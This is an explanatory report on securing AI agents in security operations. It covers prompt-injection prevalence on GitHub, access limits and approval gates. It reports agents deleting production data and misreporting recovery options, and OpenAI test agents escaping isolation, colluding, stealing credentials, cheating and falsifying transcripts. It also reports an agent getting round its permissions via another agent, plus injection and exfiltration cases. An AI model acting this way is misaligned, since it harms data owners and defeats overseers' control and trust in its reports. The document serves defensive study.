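Tests show what injected text can do, but not how often people use it. Nakibly and Babo, who work at the security company Radware, looked for it in 142.7 million GitHub issues (bug reports and requests), pull requests and comments, about two-thirds of them from June to September 2026. They searched for text that GitHub does not display to people but that an agent receives when it reads the raw page.

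About 4.9 million items contained hidden text, mostly harmless material such as notes to human editors. The researchers used two language models to narrow these down and removed text that came from projects' own templates. They read the remaining 5,251 items by hand and confirmed that 2,281 contained hidden text meant for AI agents.

| Purpose of the hidden text | Items | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinating a project's own agents | 1,519 | 67% |
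| Steering what an agent writes, such as the language of its reviews | 374 | 16% |
| Restricting agents, making them identify themselves or setting traps to expose them | 345 | 15% |
| Attacking someone else's agent | 43 | 2% |

About 98% of the items were not attacks. Most were practical instructions, and a few were hidden promotion. The rate of AI-directed text in new issues and pull requests more than doubled between June and September, mainly because more projects were coordinating their own agents. Attacks showed no clear trend.

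The 43 attacks amounted to about one in every 3.3 million items scanned. One account posted 11 of them on a single day. Some attacks may have been security research, since six sent data to services that researchers favour and several targeted projects that publicly offer rewards for reporting flaws. But 24 of the 43 (56%) addressed a specific agent that a project ran to sort incoming reports, review code or help with its CI/CD pipeline. That share rises to 75% without the 11 posts from the single account, which addressed any agent that read them. The most common aim, in 19 cases, was to steal secrets such as the access keys available to the agent.

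Nakibly and Babo replayed the 43 attacks against five models. One small, fast model carried out 19% of them, and no model complied after the researchers removed the hidden comments. Removing hidden text before an agent reads a page is therefore a promising defence on GitHub, but it also removes the notes that projects use to coordinate their own agents.

Detecting attacks with a language model was much less successful. After the template check, the model labelled 1,019 items as attacks, but only 32 of them were real. About 97% of the labels were wrong, which is another example of the base-rate problem. The model put the other 11 real attacks in a different category. A company that used such a filter to block injections would need a way to handle many false alarms.

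Even the harmless notes create some risk. In 10 projects, the researchers found 47 hidden notes that recorded an approval, a readiness to merge or a skipped check. Anyone who can comment could write a similar note, and an agent that does not check who wrote it might accept a false approval. The researchers did not see anyone copy a genuine note, and did not test whether the agents would have accepted a copy.

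The study covers only hidden text on public GitHub pages, not visible instructions or the private emails and logs that a SOC's agents read. Injection could be much more common in those emails and logs, because people who send malware already intend harm. A SOC should not assume that only one in 3.3 million of its emails will contain an attack on its agent.

### Deletions and outages

Anthropic's incident-response agent came close to making an unapproved change when it asked another agent to release a fix, but a human review gate stopped the change. The following cases went further. They involved general coding agents, but a defensive agent that repairs code or contains attacks may have similar permissions.

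Replit sells an agent that builds software from plain-language instructions. In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin was trying it out when it deleted data from a production database during a freeze on code changes. According to Fortune (2025), the agent told Lemkin that a rollback would not work, but he recovered the data manually. heise online's *Artificial intelligence* reports that the app was only a demonstration, though Lemkin lost around 100 hours of work.

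Replit had been using one database for previews, testing and production. Its chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and said it should never have been possible. Replit responded by automatically separating development databases from production ones, improving its rollback system and working on a mode in which the agent can plan but not change anything. These changes suggest the company blamed its own design as well as the model. The instruction to freeze changes had not stopped the agent, which still had the access it needed to make them.

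The agent's mistaken advice about recovery could have made things worse if Lemkin had believed it. After an agent causes damage, someone should check the backups directly instead of relying on the agent's account of what can be recovered.

Amazon disputes a *Financial Times* report on the cause of an interruption at Amazon Web Services (AWS) in December 2025. The Decoder recounts the newspaper's report that Amazon's coding agent Kiro chose to delete and recreate an environment, causing a 13-hour outage. Amazon says the cause was user error in the form of misconfigured access controls, "not AI". It says the event was extremely limited, affecting a tool for tracking cloud costs in one of its 39 regions, and that no customers enquired about it. Amazon also rejects the newspaper's claim of a second AWS outage.

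The two explanations of the December outage are compatible, since an agent may choose a destructive action and badly set permissions may allow it to succeed. Amazon is right that a person or an ordinary tool with the same permissions could have caused similar damage. But the agent's choice still matters, because a careful engineer might have chosen a less drastic repair. Amazon has since required peer review for production access.

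Amazon gave a similar explanation in March 2026 after outages on its shopping site. It said only one of the recent incidents had involved AI tools, and that its systems had allowed an engineering team's mistake to have a wider effect than it should have.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's production systems and parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well several models could exploit software flaws, so these were not defensive agents. It had left off some of the safeguards it applies for customers so that it could see the models' full abilities. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but they reached the internet.

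In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI attributes the incident partly to tasks that may have been impossible. Its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed. Many agents kept going and looked for ways to cheat. OpenAI found that similar cheating had become more common during a training run that contributed to the main model involved, and that the training had reinforced it.

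The agents could work together because they shared an internal service for installing software, and OpenAI had given many of them the same credential for it. They used the service as a message board to pass on discoveries and stolen credentials. One agent noted in its reasoning that it should not harm systems outside the task, but it proceeded after another agent, which had no authority to give permission, posted a go-ahead. Some other agents recognised the activity as wrong and refused to join in.

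OpenAI invited two staff members from the independent evaluator METR and one from the research organisation Redwood Research to examine the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 took part in the attack. The agents seemed to take part mainly to learn how the test's scorer worked. They believed it would check how they had found their answers. It would not have done so, and the attack therefore would not have improved their scores.

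The investigators also found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, though only on a small scale. An agent's own record of its actions could therefore mislead a company that relies on it, even if most of the record is accurate.

Several warnings came before the break-in. In late May, according to OpenAI, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and gaining forbidden internet access. On 27 June a security alert led responders to the test, but they advised that it did not need to stop. The shared service failed on 4 July. OpenAI repaired it and restarted its cyber tests on 7 July, when the people in charge of the response did not yet understand the significance of the messages. Agents regained internet access the next day.

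They then ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers (server processes that handle datasets), obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. At OpenAI, agents gained administrator control of a research cluster. OpenAI detected suspicious activity there on 19 July and connected it to Hugging Face the next day. OpenAI says the incident did not affect its customers' data or products. It later locked down the main model involved and delayed some of its largest training runs.

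Defensive agents helped limit the harm. OpenAI says Hugging Face's security team and agents detected and stopped the activity on Hugging Face's systems, and had begun containing it before the two companies connected their investigations.

OpenAI argues that its usual safeguards would have made a large difference. In a later test, ChatGPT's system prompt and software reduced the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure by more than a hundredfold in some cases. OpenAI also estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the Hugging Face break-in. Both findings are encouraging, but they are weaker evidence that the same safeguards would catch an unfamiliar failure, because OpenAI made them after studying the incident and had used that knowledge to improve its monitoring.

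METR's investigation has limits too. It focused on 7 to 13 July, which left out the later attack on OpenAI's infrastructure. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had to delegate much of their analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. OpenAI could redact non-public information, though METR says the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where noted.

The incident is strong evidence that capable agents can reach more than their permission list includes. OpenAI had not given these agents internet access or a way to communicate, but they obtained both through a service that seemed to have a harmless purpose. Because they had reduced safeguards and a task that required them to attack software, we cannot infer from the incident how often a customer's defensive agent would behave this way.

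### An earlier outage without AI

Security software could already cause mass disruption before companies gave AI agents any control over it. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to its Falcon software, which protects laptops and servers. Microsoft estimated that about 8.5 million Windows computers crashed. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals and banks had outages.

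The update contained detection rules that required 21 inputs, but Falcon provided only 20. When Falcon tried to read the missing input, it read memory outside the permitted area. Because Falcon runs with very high privileges inside Windows, this crashed the whole computer. CrowdStrike's checking software had not detected the mismatch, and the company had sent the update to customers without trying it on a small group first. It withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many of the affected computers could not start properly, so staff had to repair them by hand.

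The CrowdStrike crashes involved no language model, so privileged software would still be dangerous in a SOC without AI. But an agent could fail in new ways. It might isolate different machines for different mistaken reasons, whereas CrowdStrike's engineers could trace the crashes to one faulty file. A failing agent inside one company would usually affect fewer machines than Falcon did. That difference would shrink if a supplier ran the same agent for thousands of customers and changed its model or instructions for all of them at once.

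### How often agents cause harm

These incidents cannot show how dangerous agents are on average, because nobody has counted the uneventful uses. Ten serious failures would be alarming among 1,000 deployments but much less so among ten million. The number of failures is also uncertain, since companies may keep small ones private while journalists concentrate on dramatic ones.

According to internal OpenAI data reported in *OpenAI Deploys GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents for Misalignment Risks* (Ellis, 2026), the company's monitor had examined tens of millions of coding-agent runs over five months by March 2026. None triggered the most serious type of alert. About 1,000 runs, fewer than one in 10,000, triggered a moderate alert, many because staff were deliberately testing the system. These figures include only behaviour that the monitor recognised. OpenAI was not running such monitors on the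 tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in, so the low count from monitored work could not have revealed the danger there.

OpenAI also compared two newer models in a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. GPT-6 Astra received roughly half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. This suggests newer models may be safer at the same work, although a model that recognises a test may behave better than in production. Neither set of figures measures how often an agent in a SOC would isolate the wrong server.

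Even a low error rate can matter when an agent acts often. If a company's agent took 200 containment actions a day and one in 10,000 caused a serious outage, the company could expect an outage about every 50 days. At two actions a day, the average gap would be nearly 14 years. To estimate its own risk, a company would need to record every action its agent takes, including those that cause no trouble, and check a sample for unreported harm.

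## Limiting what an agent can reach

An organisation can reduce the harm from each mistake an agent makes by restricting what the agent can reach, even if it can't get the agent to make fewer mistakes. These limits are most reliable when software outside the agent enforces them.

### Instructions and enforced limits

A network rule that blocks an agent's access to production servers works regardless of what the model has read. Writing "do not touch production systems" in the agent's prompt, the text that sets out its task, is the easiest way to restrict it, but a prompt injection can override that instruction because the model reads both as text.

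Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes an internal exercise from February 2026 in which a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a ready-made prompt. Alongside ordinary set-up steps, the prompt contained instructions to read the file that holds the employee's Amazon cloud credentials and send the contents to an outside address. Claude did both in 24 of 25 runs. Because the request came from the legitimate user, the model's safeguards had nothing unusual to detect. Either hiding the credentials file from the agent or blocking the outside address would have stopped the theft.

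All 25 runs used one deceptive prompt, so they don't give a general failure rate. On a prompt injection benchmark, attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt and 5–6% after 100 attempts that adapted to its responses. Training clearly helps, but an attacker who can send a hundred emails has a realistic chance of succeeding. Instructions are still useful for preferences that access rules cannot easily express, such as choosing the smallest repair.

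### Identities and credentials

A system can apply different limits to different agents only if it can tell them apart. ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend giving each agent its own identity and cryptographic keys, and refusing access to any agent missing from a trusted register. With separate identities, the SOC can disable a misbehaving anti-phishing agent without stopping the patching agent. If agents share an account, the logs may not show which one acted.

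Specialists disagree about whether an agent that works for one person should ever use that person's login. In Help Net Security's *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents* (2026), Vinay Thakker, chief technology officer of KloudStax, says it never should. He recommends attaching both the agent's identity and the person's to each request, so that the agent can do only what both are allowed to do. Clinton (2026), in *Zero risk isn't the job*, accepts a person's credentials when that person is at the keyboard and answers for the result, but warns that accountability becomes unclear when an agent uses someone's authority in systems that the person is not watching. Thakker and Clinton would both give a separate account to an agent that serves the whole business, as most SOC agents do.

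Standards for agent identity and authorization are still developing. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) is a concept paper drafted for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. It drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026).

An agent proves its identity to other systems with a credential, often a token (a string of characters those systems accept). For code repair, Czarniak recommends short-lived tokens tied to one repository and branch (a separate line of changes). An attacker who finds an expired token in a log cannot use it.

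An organisation can also keep the credential away from the agent by using a proxy, a program that sits between the agent and other systems and adds the credential to each request. Thakker recommends combining a proxy with short-lived credentials, but describes several ways to get this wrong. If a long-lived renewal token is stored beside the short-lived credential, a thief can use it to keep obtaining new ones. A proxy that adds credentials to every request will also add them to requests planted by an attacker. Even a well-designed proxy cannot stop a hijacked agent from misusing its legitimate access.

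### Read-only access

Read-only access prevents an agent from deleting a database or disabling an account, even if it misreads the evidence, but the agent can still leak what it reads. ITPro's *AI agents are gaining employee-level access. How partners can stop over-privileged automation* reports that researchers manipulated GitHub Agentic Workflows, which runs coding agents on repositories, into publishing private information in public comments. The agent could both read the private repositories and post to the public page. A company should therefore consider what an agent can read together with where its output goes.

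In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C favours a strict rule that a model should have no more privileges than the person whose text it is processing. An agent reading a stranger's email would then have only the stranger's access. This would be safe, but it would prevent a security operations centre's agent from checking who else had received the email.

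AWS's *Balancing speed and safety* proposes a looser arrangement, in which one agent with read-only access handles untrusted material and another takes actions. This is more practical for a SOC, although the first agent's report could carry planted text to the second. A report with fixed fields, such as a machine's name and a verdict, leaves less room for such text than a written summary does.

### Isolation, network destinations and tools

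An isolated workload runs in its own container or virtual machine, which usually lasts only as long as the task. A destructive command that the agent runs there should damage only what that environment contains. Clinton adds that the environment should never hold a credential worth stealing.

Isolation can fail when environments share resources. OpenAI's test agents, for example, reached the internet through a shared service for installing software. Isolation can also hide an agent from the security team. Endpoint detection software cannot monitor activity inside the virtual machine that Anthropic built for Claude Cowork, its agent for office work. Administrators can export the event logs afterwards, but Anthropic acknowledges that this is not the same as live monitoring.

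A list of permitted network destinations makes it harder for a hijacked agent to send stolen data out. Clinton calls it the strongest control against prompt injection. But each entry on the list may permit more than the company intended. In a case that an outsider reported to Anthropic, a malicious file contained instructions for Claude Cowork to upload a user's other files to Anthropic's service, using the attacker's account key. The network filter let the files through because the address was approved. Anthropic now also checks that each request carries the session's own token. A SOC could have the same problem with a malware-lookup site that accepts uploads.

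A list of approved tools should also specify versions, because a safe tool can change. Czarniak warns that an update can silently add malicious components to a harmless plug-in. A company can lock the version of a tool on its own machines, but a tool on a supplier's servers can change at any time after approval. Locking a version also delays security patches, so somebody has to keep the list up to date. Even an unchanged tool can return text that an attacker wrote.

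Companies can also remove individual actions from a tool. Clinton suggests removing the delete action if a company's worst fear is losing its production database. However, an agent with a browser or a command line might still find another way to delete the database.

### A permission check at every action

ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend that a central service check an agent's permissions at each request, not only at start-up, so that the agent doesn't act on outdated ones. Google's *Going beyond zero* likewise proposes deciding whether to allow each action on the specific resource it affects, instead of granting broad access.

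*The Agent Access Model*, a design by Silverlock published by Cloudflare, goes further by making access depend on what the agent has already read. In Silverlock's example, an agent compares a payment processor's report with two ledgers every night. It starts with permission to contact the processor, read the ledgers, open a support case and post a summary to the finance team. After the agent fetches the confidential report, but before it sees the contents, the system withdraws its access to the processor and to support. The agent then reads a ledger entry with planted instructions to attach the full account history to a support case. The system blocks the attempt, although it would have allowed a support case at the start.

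This illustrates the design but does not test it. The agent could still leak data through a destination that remains open. If the permission service failed, Silverlock would block further actions, which is safer for confidential data but could stop a SOC's agents during an attack.

Checking every action also does not establish whether a permitted action is wise. Anthropic's *Zero Trust for AI agents* (2026) warns that traditional access controls do not prevent agents from misusing legitimate permissions. An agent permitted to isolate employee laptops would pass the check even if the laptop it chose was not infected.

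### Dividing an investigation from a release

Separation of duties means dividing a task so that no person or agent can complete a harmful action alone. ASD's ACSC and its partners suggest roles such as Reader, Orchestrator and Actuator, with clear boundaries and delegated powers that expire. They don't define the roles, but judging by their names, a Reader gathers evidence, an Orchestrator assigns the next step and an Actuator changes systems.

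Suppose an alert shows that one customer has downloaded thousands of other customers' invoices. An agent acting as the Reader searches the web server's logs and reports that the invoice page does not check who owns an invoice. A small program, the Orchestrator, sends this report to a second agent, which drafts a fix in its own branch and opens a pull request. The release system, the Actuator, is ordinary software that runs the tests, waits for an engineer's approval and puts the new version into production. Neither agent can change the release system's settings or give the approval.

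| What an intruder takes over | What the intruder gains | What remains protected |
|---|---|---|
| Investigating agent | The logs it can read and the ability to file a false report | The source code and the live site |
| Orchestrator | The reports and the ability to drop or invent tasks | The full logs, the source code and the live site |
| Drafting agent | The invoice page's code and the ability to propose a harmful change | The logs, and the live site if review catches the change |
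| Release system | The ability to put any code on the live site | Very little, since that code could read customer data |
| One agent that investigates, drafts and releases | The logs, the code and control of the live site | Very little |

The release system is still a valuable target, but it doesn't interpret text from attackers, as the investigating agent must. An intruder who plants text in the logs has to deceive the investigating agent, get the drafting agent to write a harmful change, and get that change past the tests and the engineer. If the chances of success at these steps were 5%, 10% and 10%, the whole attack would succeed once in 2,000 attempts:

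0.05 × 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.0005

If one agent held all three powers, an attacker might only need to deceive that agent, and could succeed once in 20 attempts. Dividing the powers between two agents would reduce this risk less if both used the same model, since text that deceives one may also deceive the other.

According to GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026), GitHub Agentic Workflows uses a similar division. The agent can read the repository but can only queue changes. After it finishes, other software rejects any type of change that the workflow's author did not permit, enforces limits such as three pull requests per run, and removes secrets. A separate job with its own permissions then applies the approved changes. Researchers extracted private information from this same service. A filter that removes passwords may not detect other confidential text.

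### Anthropic's incident-response agent

The Anthropic agent that asked another agent to release a fix had few powers of its own. It could read production logs, post messages on the company's Slack and write new documents, such as post-incident reviews. It could not edit or delete anything, change permissions or contact outside addresses.

Before deploying the agent, Clinton's team asked what untrusted content it would read, what it could do and on whose behalf, how much harm it could cause, and whether staff could see its actions. The team decided that it would read no untrusted content, because the logs and Slack messages were internal. The worst outcome they could think of was the agent posting mildly sensitive log lines in a channel that was already restricted. Other companies should be careful about treating logs as trusted, since a web server's logs often contain text that visitors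 sent.

In November 2025 Anthropic moved the agent from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Opus 4.5 and changed nothing else. During an incident soon afterwards, the agent found the cause in an error trace before the responsible person arrived. According to its reasoning logs, it recognised that its assigned work was done and considered fixing the problem itself. It did not have permission to change code, so it used Slack to contact another Claude agent that did.

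Clinton's two accounts of the request differ slightly. In *Zero risk isn't the job*, the agent asked for someone to "write the fix", while in Clinton's account of Anthropic's development process, it asked the other agent to push the fix. In both, the change had to pass a human review gate. The fuller account adds that a person reviewed the fix and then released it, so the gate held the change for inspection rather than rejecting it.

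The agent had stayed within its permissions. Anthropic had allowed it to post on Slack, which seemed harmless until a more capable model used Slack to ask for help. The risk assessment had covered what the agent could do directly, but not what other agents might do at its request. An agent's reach includes the powers of every agent that will act on its messages, and of any agents those agents can ask in turn. These routes multiply quickly. If 20 agents share a chat service, each can make requests of 19 others, which gives 380 direct routes.

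Thakker's rule for people and agents could also work between agents. If the second agent had been limited to what both agents were permitted to do, it would have refused to write the fix, because the first agent could not change code. Anthropic would then have lost a useful fix. A milder rule would let the first agent request a draft fix but never its release. Michael Scott, Immuta's chief information security officer, adds in Help Net Security's *Immuta CISO predicts critical AI incidents at major enterprises within 18 months* (2026) that an agent delegating a task should pass on only the permissions the task needs.

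Anthropic kept the new behaviour and made it a regular part of incident response, in channels where staff can watch. Clinton thinks the worst possible outcome was someone's production log line ending up in a proposed code change. This seems too optimistic, because the second agent could also have proposed a harmful change, and the company would have depended on the reviewer to notice. Clinton is right more broadly that limits should be based on access and actions, not on what the current model seems able to do.

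### What the limits cost

Any limit can deprive an agent of something it needs. In the invoice example, the drafting agent cannot see the logs, so it may have no evidence that accountants also download invoices for their clients. It can request more information, but each request takes time, and a delay of a few minutes during an attack could let the intruder reach another system.

Somebody also has to write and maintain the rules. Silverlock suggests one template for each type of task, so that a SOC running 10,000 investigations of suspicious sign-ins needs one set of permissions instead of 10,000. Not all limits slow the work down. When Anthropic put Claude Code in a sandbox where it could work freely within a defined area, its requests for permission fell by 84%.

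If the limits cause too many delays, staff will ask for exceptions. Silverlock notes that the people who set policies may grant too much access to avoid support requests, and AWS warns that teams find ways around controls that delay them. Temporary access can also become permanent when a trial ends but its token stays active. AWS recommends documented approval for exceptions to its security checks, and expiry dates would help to end any that are forgotten.

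Reviewing which permissions agents use can reveal excess access. But an unused permission may exist for a rare emergency, such as restoring a backup, so the reviewer should ask the system's owner before removing it.

### Emergency access that expires

During an attack, an agent may need extra access that nobody anticipated. ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend issuing credentials for high-impact actions only when the agent needs them, and withdrawing the extra rights as soon as the work is finished. They would also forbid agents from changing their own privileges. Silverlock would grant wider access only by starting a new, isolated task with a fixed scope and time limit, so the original agent never gains the extra access.

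For example, an agent investigating a phishing attack at 2 a.m. might need to read the finance director's mailbox. It reports what it needs and why. The analyst on duty checks the original alert, because an attacker who controls the agent could invent an emergency. The analyst then starts a new task that can read only that mailbox, and only for 30 minutes. The access ends automatically, and only a person can renew it.

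If the time limit on the agent's access expires halfway through containment, some infected machines may remain connected, so the analyst should receive a warning beforehand. Expiry also doesn't undo what the agent has already done. The agent may have copied private messages into its report, and any account it created with emergency powers would still exist. Staff should check for both afterwards.

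The SOC must also be able to withdraw access early. In MeriTalk's *Agencies Urge AI Agent Access Limits, Weigh Human Oversight* (2026), Felipe Fernandez of the security company Fortinet Federal says the employees responsible for an agent need a "kill switch". Claude Cowork has a single setting that cuts off every user's agent from its connected services, even in sessions already running.

People need emergency access too, because ransomware groups often attack the systems that manage accounts. The SOC should keep a few emergency accounts that work without those systems, store their credentials where no agent can reach them, and test the accounts regularly.

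## Deciding which actions need a person's approval

Even an agent with tightly limited access can take some actions at the wrong moment, such as isolating a laptop. A person can check these actions, but nobody has time to check them all, so the organisation must choose which ones need approval first.

### Checking before, during or after an action

Suppose an agent's next step is to isolate a server. If the company uses an approval gate, the agent must wait until a named person approves. Under live supervision, the agent isolates the server at once while an analyst watches and can interrupt or reverse the action. In an audit, someone uses the records to review the decision later.

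Only requiring a person's approval before an agent acts can prevent its first mistake. A supervisor watching the agent work could stop it partway through wrongly isolating 40 laptops one after another, but would probably be too late to stop it from deleting a file. An audit comes after the damage, but can reveal a repeated error before it does more harm. ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend building all three kinds of check into an agent's work.

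People can also intervene while an agent is planning. Dhanorkar (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, found that software developers set limits beforehand, plan the work with the agent, watch it work and review the results. A reviewer can also edit a proposed action, as well as approve or reject it. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), AWS's Bedrock Agents can hand an action back to a person, who changes the details before it runs. If an agent proposed isolating a server completely, an analyst could then change the action to block only one outside address.

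### Five levels of autonomy

*A Unified Framework for Human-AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (Mohsin, Janicke and colleagues, 2025) adapts the levels of automation for self-driving cars to the work of a security operations centre (SOC).

| Autonomy level | Who acts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0, manual | Analysts do everything | An analyst reads raw logs and blocks an address |
| 1, assisted | AI advises and analysts act | Software ranks the alerts and an analyst resets a password |
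| 2, semi-autonomous | AI prepares an action and waits for approval | Software asks before isolating a critical server |
| 3, conditional | AI acts within set limits and analysts handle exceptions | An agent removes phishing emails and isolates infected laptops |
| 4, fully autonomous | AI acts and analysts audit it | An agent contains ransomware and starts the recovery |

The largest transfer of authority comes between levels 2 and 3, where the agent begins to act without approval for each step.

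Mohsin and colleagues also propose a formula for how much autonomy a task should have, with every term between 0 and 1:

Autonomy = 1 − (weighted complexity + weighted risk) × (1 − trust)

The formula sensibly calls for more human control over complex or risky tasks, but it lets trust cancel out risk. For example, if a task has the maximum risk of 1 and a complexity of 0.5, both weighted at 0.5, a trust of 0.9 gives an autonomy of 0.925, which falls in level 4. At a trust of 1, risk has no effect. An agent with an excellent record could therefore be allowed to wipe the company's backups without asking. Mohsin and colleagues demonstrated their framework in a simulated SOC, so it remains unclear whether the levels reduce harm in a real one.

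### A separate level for each kind of action

Setting one level for a whole agent is too crude, because an agent that can safely read logs by itself may not be able to delete them safely. A company can instead set a level for each of five kinds of action.

An agent's actions can be divided into five kinds. Reading changes nothing, though it can expose private data. Writing means making a change that the agent can undo in the same system, such as isolating a laptop. Sending covers any message to people outside the team, which nobody can take back. Spending commits money or computing capacity. Deleting means removing something that staff can recover only from a backup, if at all. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) uses similar categories in a study of people without a software background, so the division also makes sense outside security.

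Some actions belong to a more serious category than they seem to. Ending a suspicious program counts as deleting, even though someone can restart it, because it destroys whatever the program held in memory, which may be the only evidence of what an intruder did. Moving a file into quarantine also counts as deleting, because the quarantine may fail or discard its copy after a few weeks. When one command combines two kinds of action, the lower level applies. If an agent may disable accounts at level 3 but send messages only at level 2, a command that disables an account and emails its owner needs approval.

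A cautious company might start with these levels:

| Agent | Read | Write | Send | Spend | Delete |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability scanner | 4 for code and test systems in scope | 4 for filing findings | 1 for reports to outside maintainers | 3, up to a daily cap | 3 for test environments it created |
| Code reviewer | 4 for the repositories it reviews | 4 for comments, 2 for merges | 1 for replies to outside contributors | 3, up to a cap per review | 0 (engineers remove old branches) |
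| Incident responder | 4 for logs, 2 for private mailboxes | 3 for up to five laptops an hour, 2 for servers and accounts | 2 for messages to affected staff | 1 for hiring outside help | 2 for ending programs and removing emails |

The scanner can draft reports to outside maintainers but not send them, because a report sent to the wrong person would reveal an unpatched flaw. The incident responder reads text that attackers may have written, so its disruptive or lasting actions stay at level 2 or below. The exception is isolating laptops, where the hourly cap limits the damage a prompt injection could do.

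The table is useful only if software enforces it. Sasha Slankamenac, an architect at the technology company Dariel, tells IT-Online that where an action needs approval, the workflow itself should be unable to continue without it. If an email system cannot hold deletions for approval, the company should remove the agent's permission to delete emails.

### Rules for placing the gates

ASD's ACSC and its partners advise organisations to classify an agent's actions by potential impact, likelihood and reversibility. In incident response, that means asking how many people a wrong action would affect, how often the agent is likely to take it, and whether staff could undo it before the harm spread. The agencies want a person to approve high-impact actions in advance, such as system resets and the deletion of critical records, where an error could do serious harm. They also advise holding any request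 to delete logs until someone has reviewed it, which would have stopped the patching agent in their example from erasing the firewall logs.

The people who design or operate the system should decide when an action needs approval, and should never leave this to the agent. An agent that misreads an alert may also misjudge the danger of acting on it, and an attacker who can deceive the agent about the alert can probably deceive it about the danger too. The agencies want agents to stop and consult a person when they are uncertain, so an agent may ask for approval when it isn't required, but may not waive a requirement.

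An approval requirement should cover a result, however the agent tries to achieve it. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, one interviewee refused several requests and then saw the agent continue another way. Requiring approval for the command that isolates a server achieves little if the agent can cut the server off by changing a firewall rule without approval.

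Some requests also look harmless on their own. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the information needed to judge an action may not be in the action itself. Suppose a company has two administrator accounts. Disabling one is safe, but disabling the other an hour later locks everybody out. The two requests look almost the same, so the approver needs to see how many accounts would remain.

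### When waiting costs more than a mistake

Approval takes time, during which a real intruder can do more damage. A simple calculation shows when waiting for approval does more harm than it prevents. Let *p* be the probability that the threat is real, *H* the harm avoided by acting now instead of after approval, and *C* the harm caused by acting wrongly.

If the agent acts at once, the company pays *C* only when the threat is false, so the expected cost is (1 − *p*) × *C*. If the agent waits, the company suffers *H* only when the threat is real, so the expected cost is *p* × *H*. Acting at once is cheaper on average when:

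(1 − *p*) × *C* < *p* × *H*

which rearranges to:

*p* > *C* / (*C* + *H*)

Suppose that wrongly isolating an employee's laptop costs $200 in lost work, while leaving an infected one connected until an analyst responds costs $20,000. For a trading server, suppose a wrong isolation costs $500,000 and the delay costs $200,000. These figures are invented, but they give very different thresholds:

Laptop: 200 / (200 + 20,000) ≈ 1%

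Trading server: 500,000 / (500,000 + 200,000) ≈ 71%

The threshold also depends on how quickly someone can respond. If an analyst answers within a minute and the delay costs only $1,000, the laptop's threshold rises to about 17%. An agent may therefore need more freedom at night than during the day.

In the earlier example of a SOC with 10,000 alerts, only about 9% of the alerts that the agent flagged were real attacks. If each flagged alert concerned a different laptop, isolating all of those laptops would cost about $20,000 in wrong isolations and avoid about $190,000 in harm. By this calculation, automatic isolation can be worthwhile even if most isolations are mistakes. Slankamenac is much stricter, suggesting that a company's leaders might accept errors in 1–2% of automatic actions. His figure has some merit, because many wrong isolations at once may cost more than the same number spread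 out. Cutting off 100 people at once could halt a whole department, and employees who repeatedly lose access will press the SOC to switch the agent off.

The calculation can also go badly wrong if the agent's probabilities are poorly calibrated. In a well-calibrated agent, for example, about 90% of the alerts rated at 90% turn out to be real. If only 60% were real, the agent would still isolate the trading server because 90% is above the threshold. The expected cost would be $200,000, compared with $120,000 for waiting. Where the threshold is low, an agent that gave every harmless-looking alert a 2% chance of being real would isolate every laptop, even if the true figure were 0.1%. The SOC should therefore compare the agent's estimates with what investigations later find, separately for each type of alert.

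An agent's past accuracy offers little protection against an attacker who can manipulate the evidence it uses. If an attacker plants log entries that make a healthy trading server look infected, the agent may report a 95% probability of infection and cause the outage the attacker wanted. Before allowing an automatic response, the company could require a second signal from a source that the attacker is unlikely to control.

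Averages are also a poor guide when nobody can undo the loss. A company can absorb many $200 mistakes, but it may not survive the destruction of its only customer database, however rare that mistake is. Some harms, such as shutting down a hospital system that patients depend on, can't sensibly be given a price. Actions that risk either kind of harm should require approval whatever *p* is.

Finally, the formula assumes that the approver always makes the right decision. If the approver stopped only half of the wrong isolations, waiting for approval would avoid only half of *C*, and the trading server's threshold would fall from 71% to about 56%. A company in that position should try to improve its approvals before it gives the agent more freedom.

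### How often approvers catch mistakes

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on automated output and discount evidence against it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes errors of commission, in which people follow bad advice, from errors of omission, in which they miss a problem that the system did not flag. An approval gate can prevent only errors of commission, because an agent that overlooks an intruder makes no request for a person to review.

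*International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI system's labels. They were less likely to correct a mistake when doing so took extra effort. Approval has the same weakness, since clicking "approve" is usually easier than investigating.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,053 paid testers working on coding tasks. The researchers changed one permission request per tester to show a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, whereas an automated checker blocked it in 937 cases (89%). Testers refused about 17% of the time early in a session, but only about 5% of the time after 50 or more requests. Adding their judgement to the automated check would have helped very little, because they refused only six of the 116 commands that the checker allowed.

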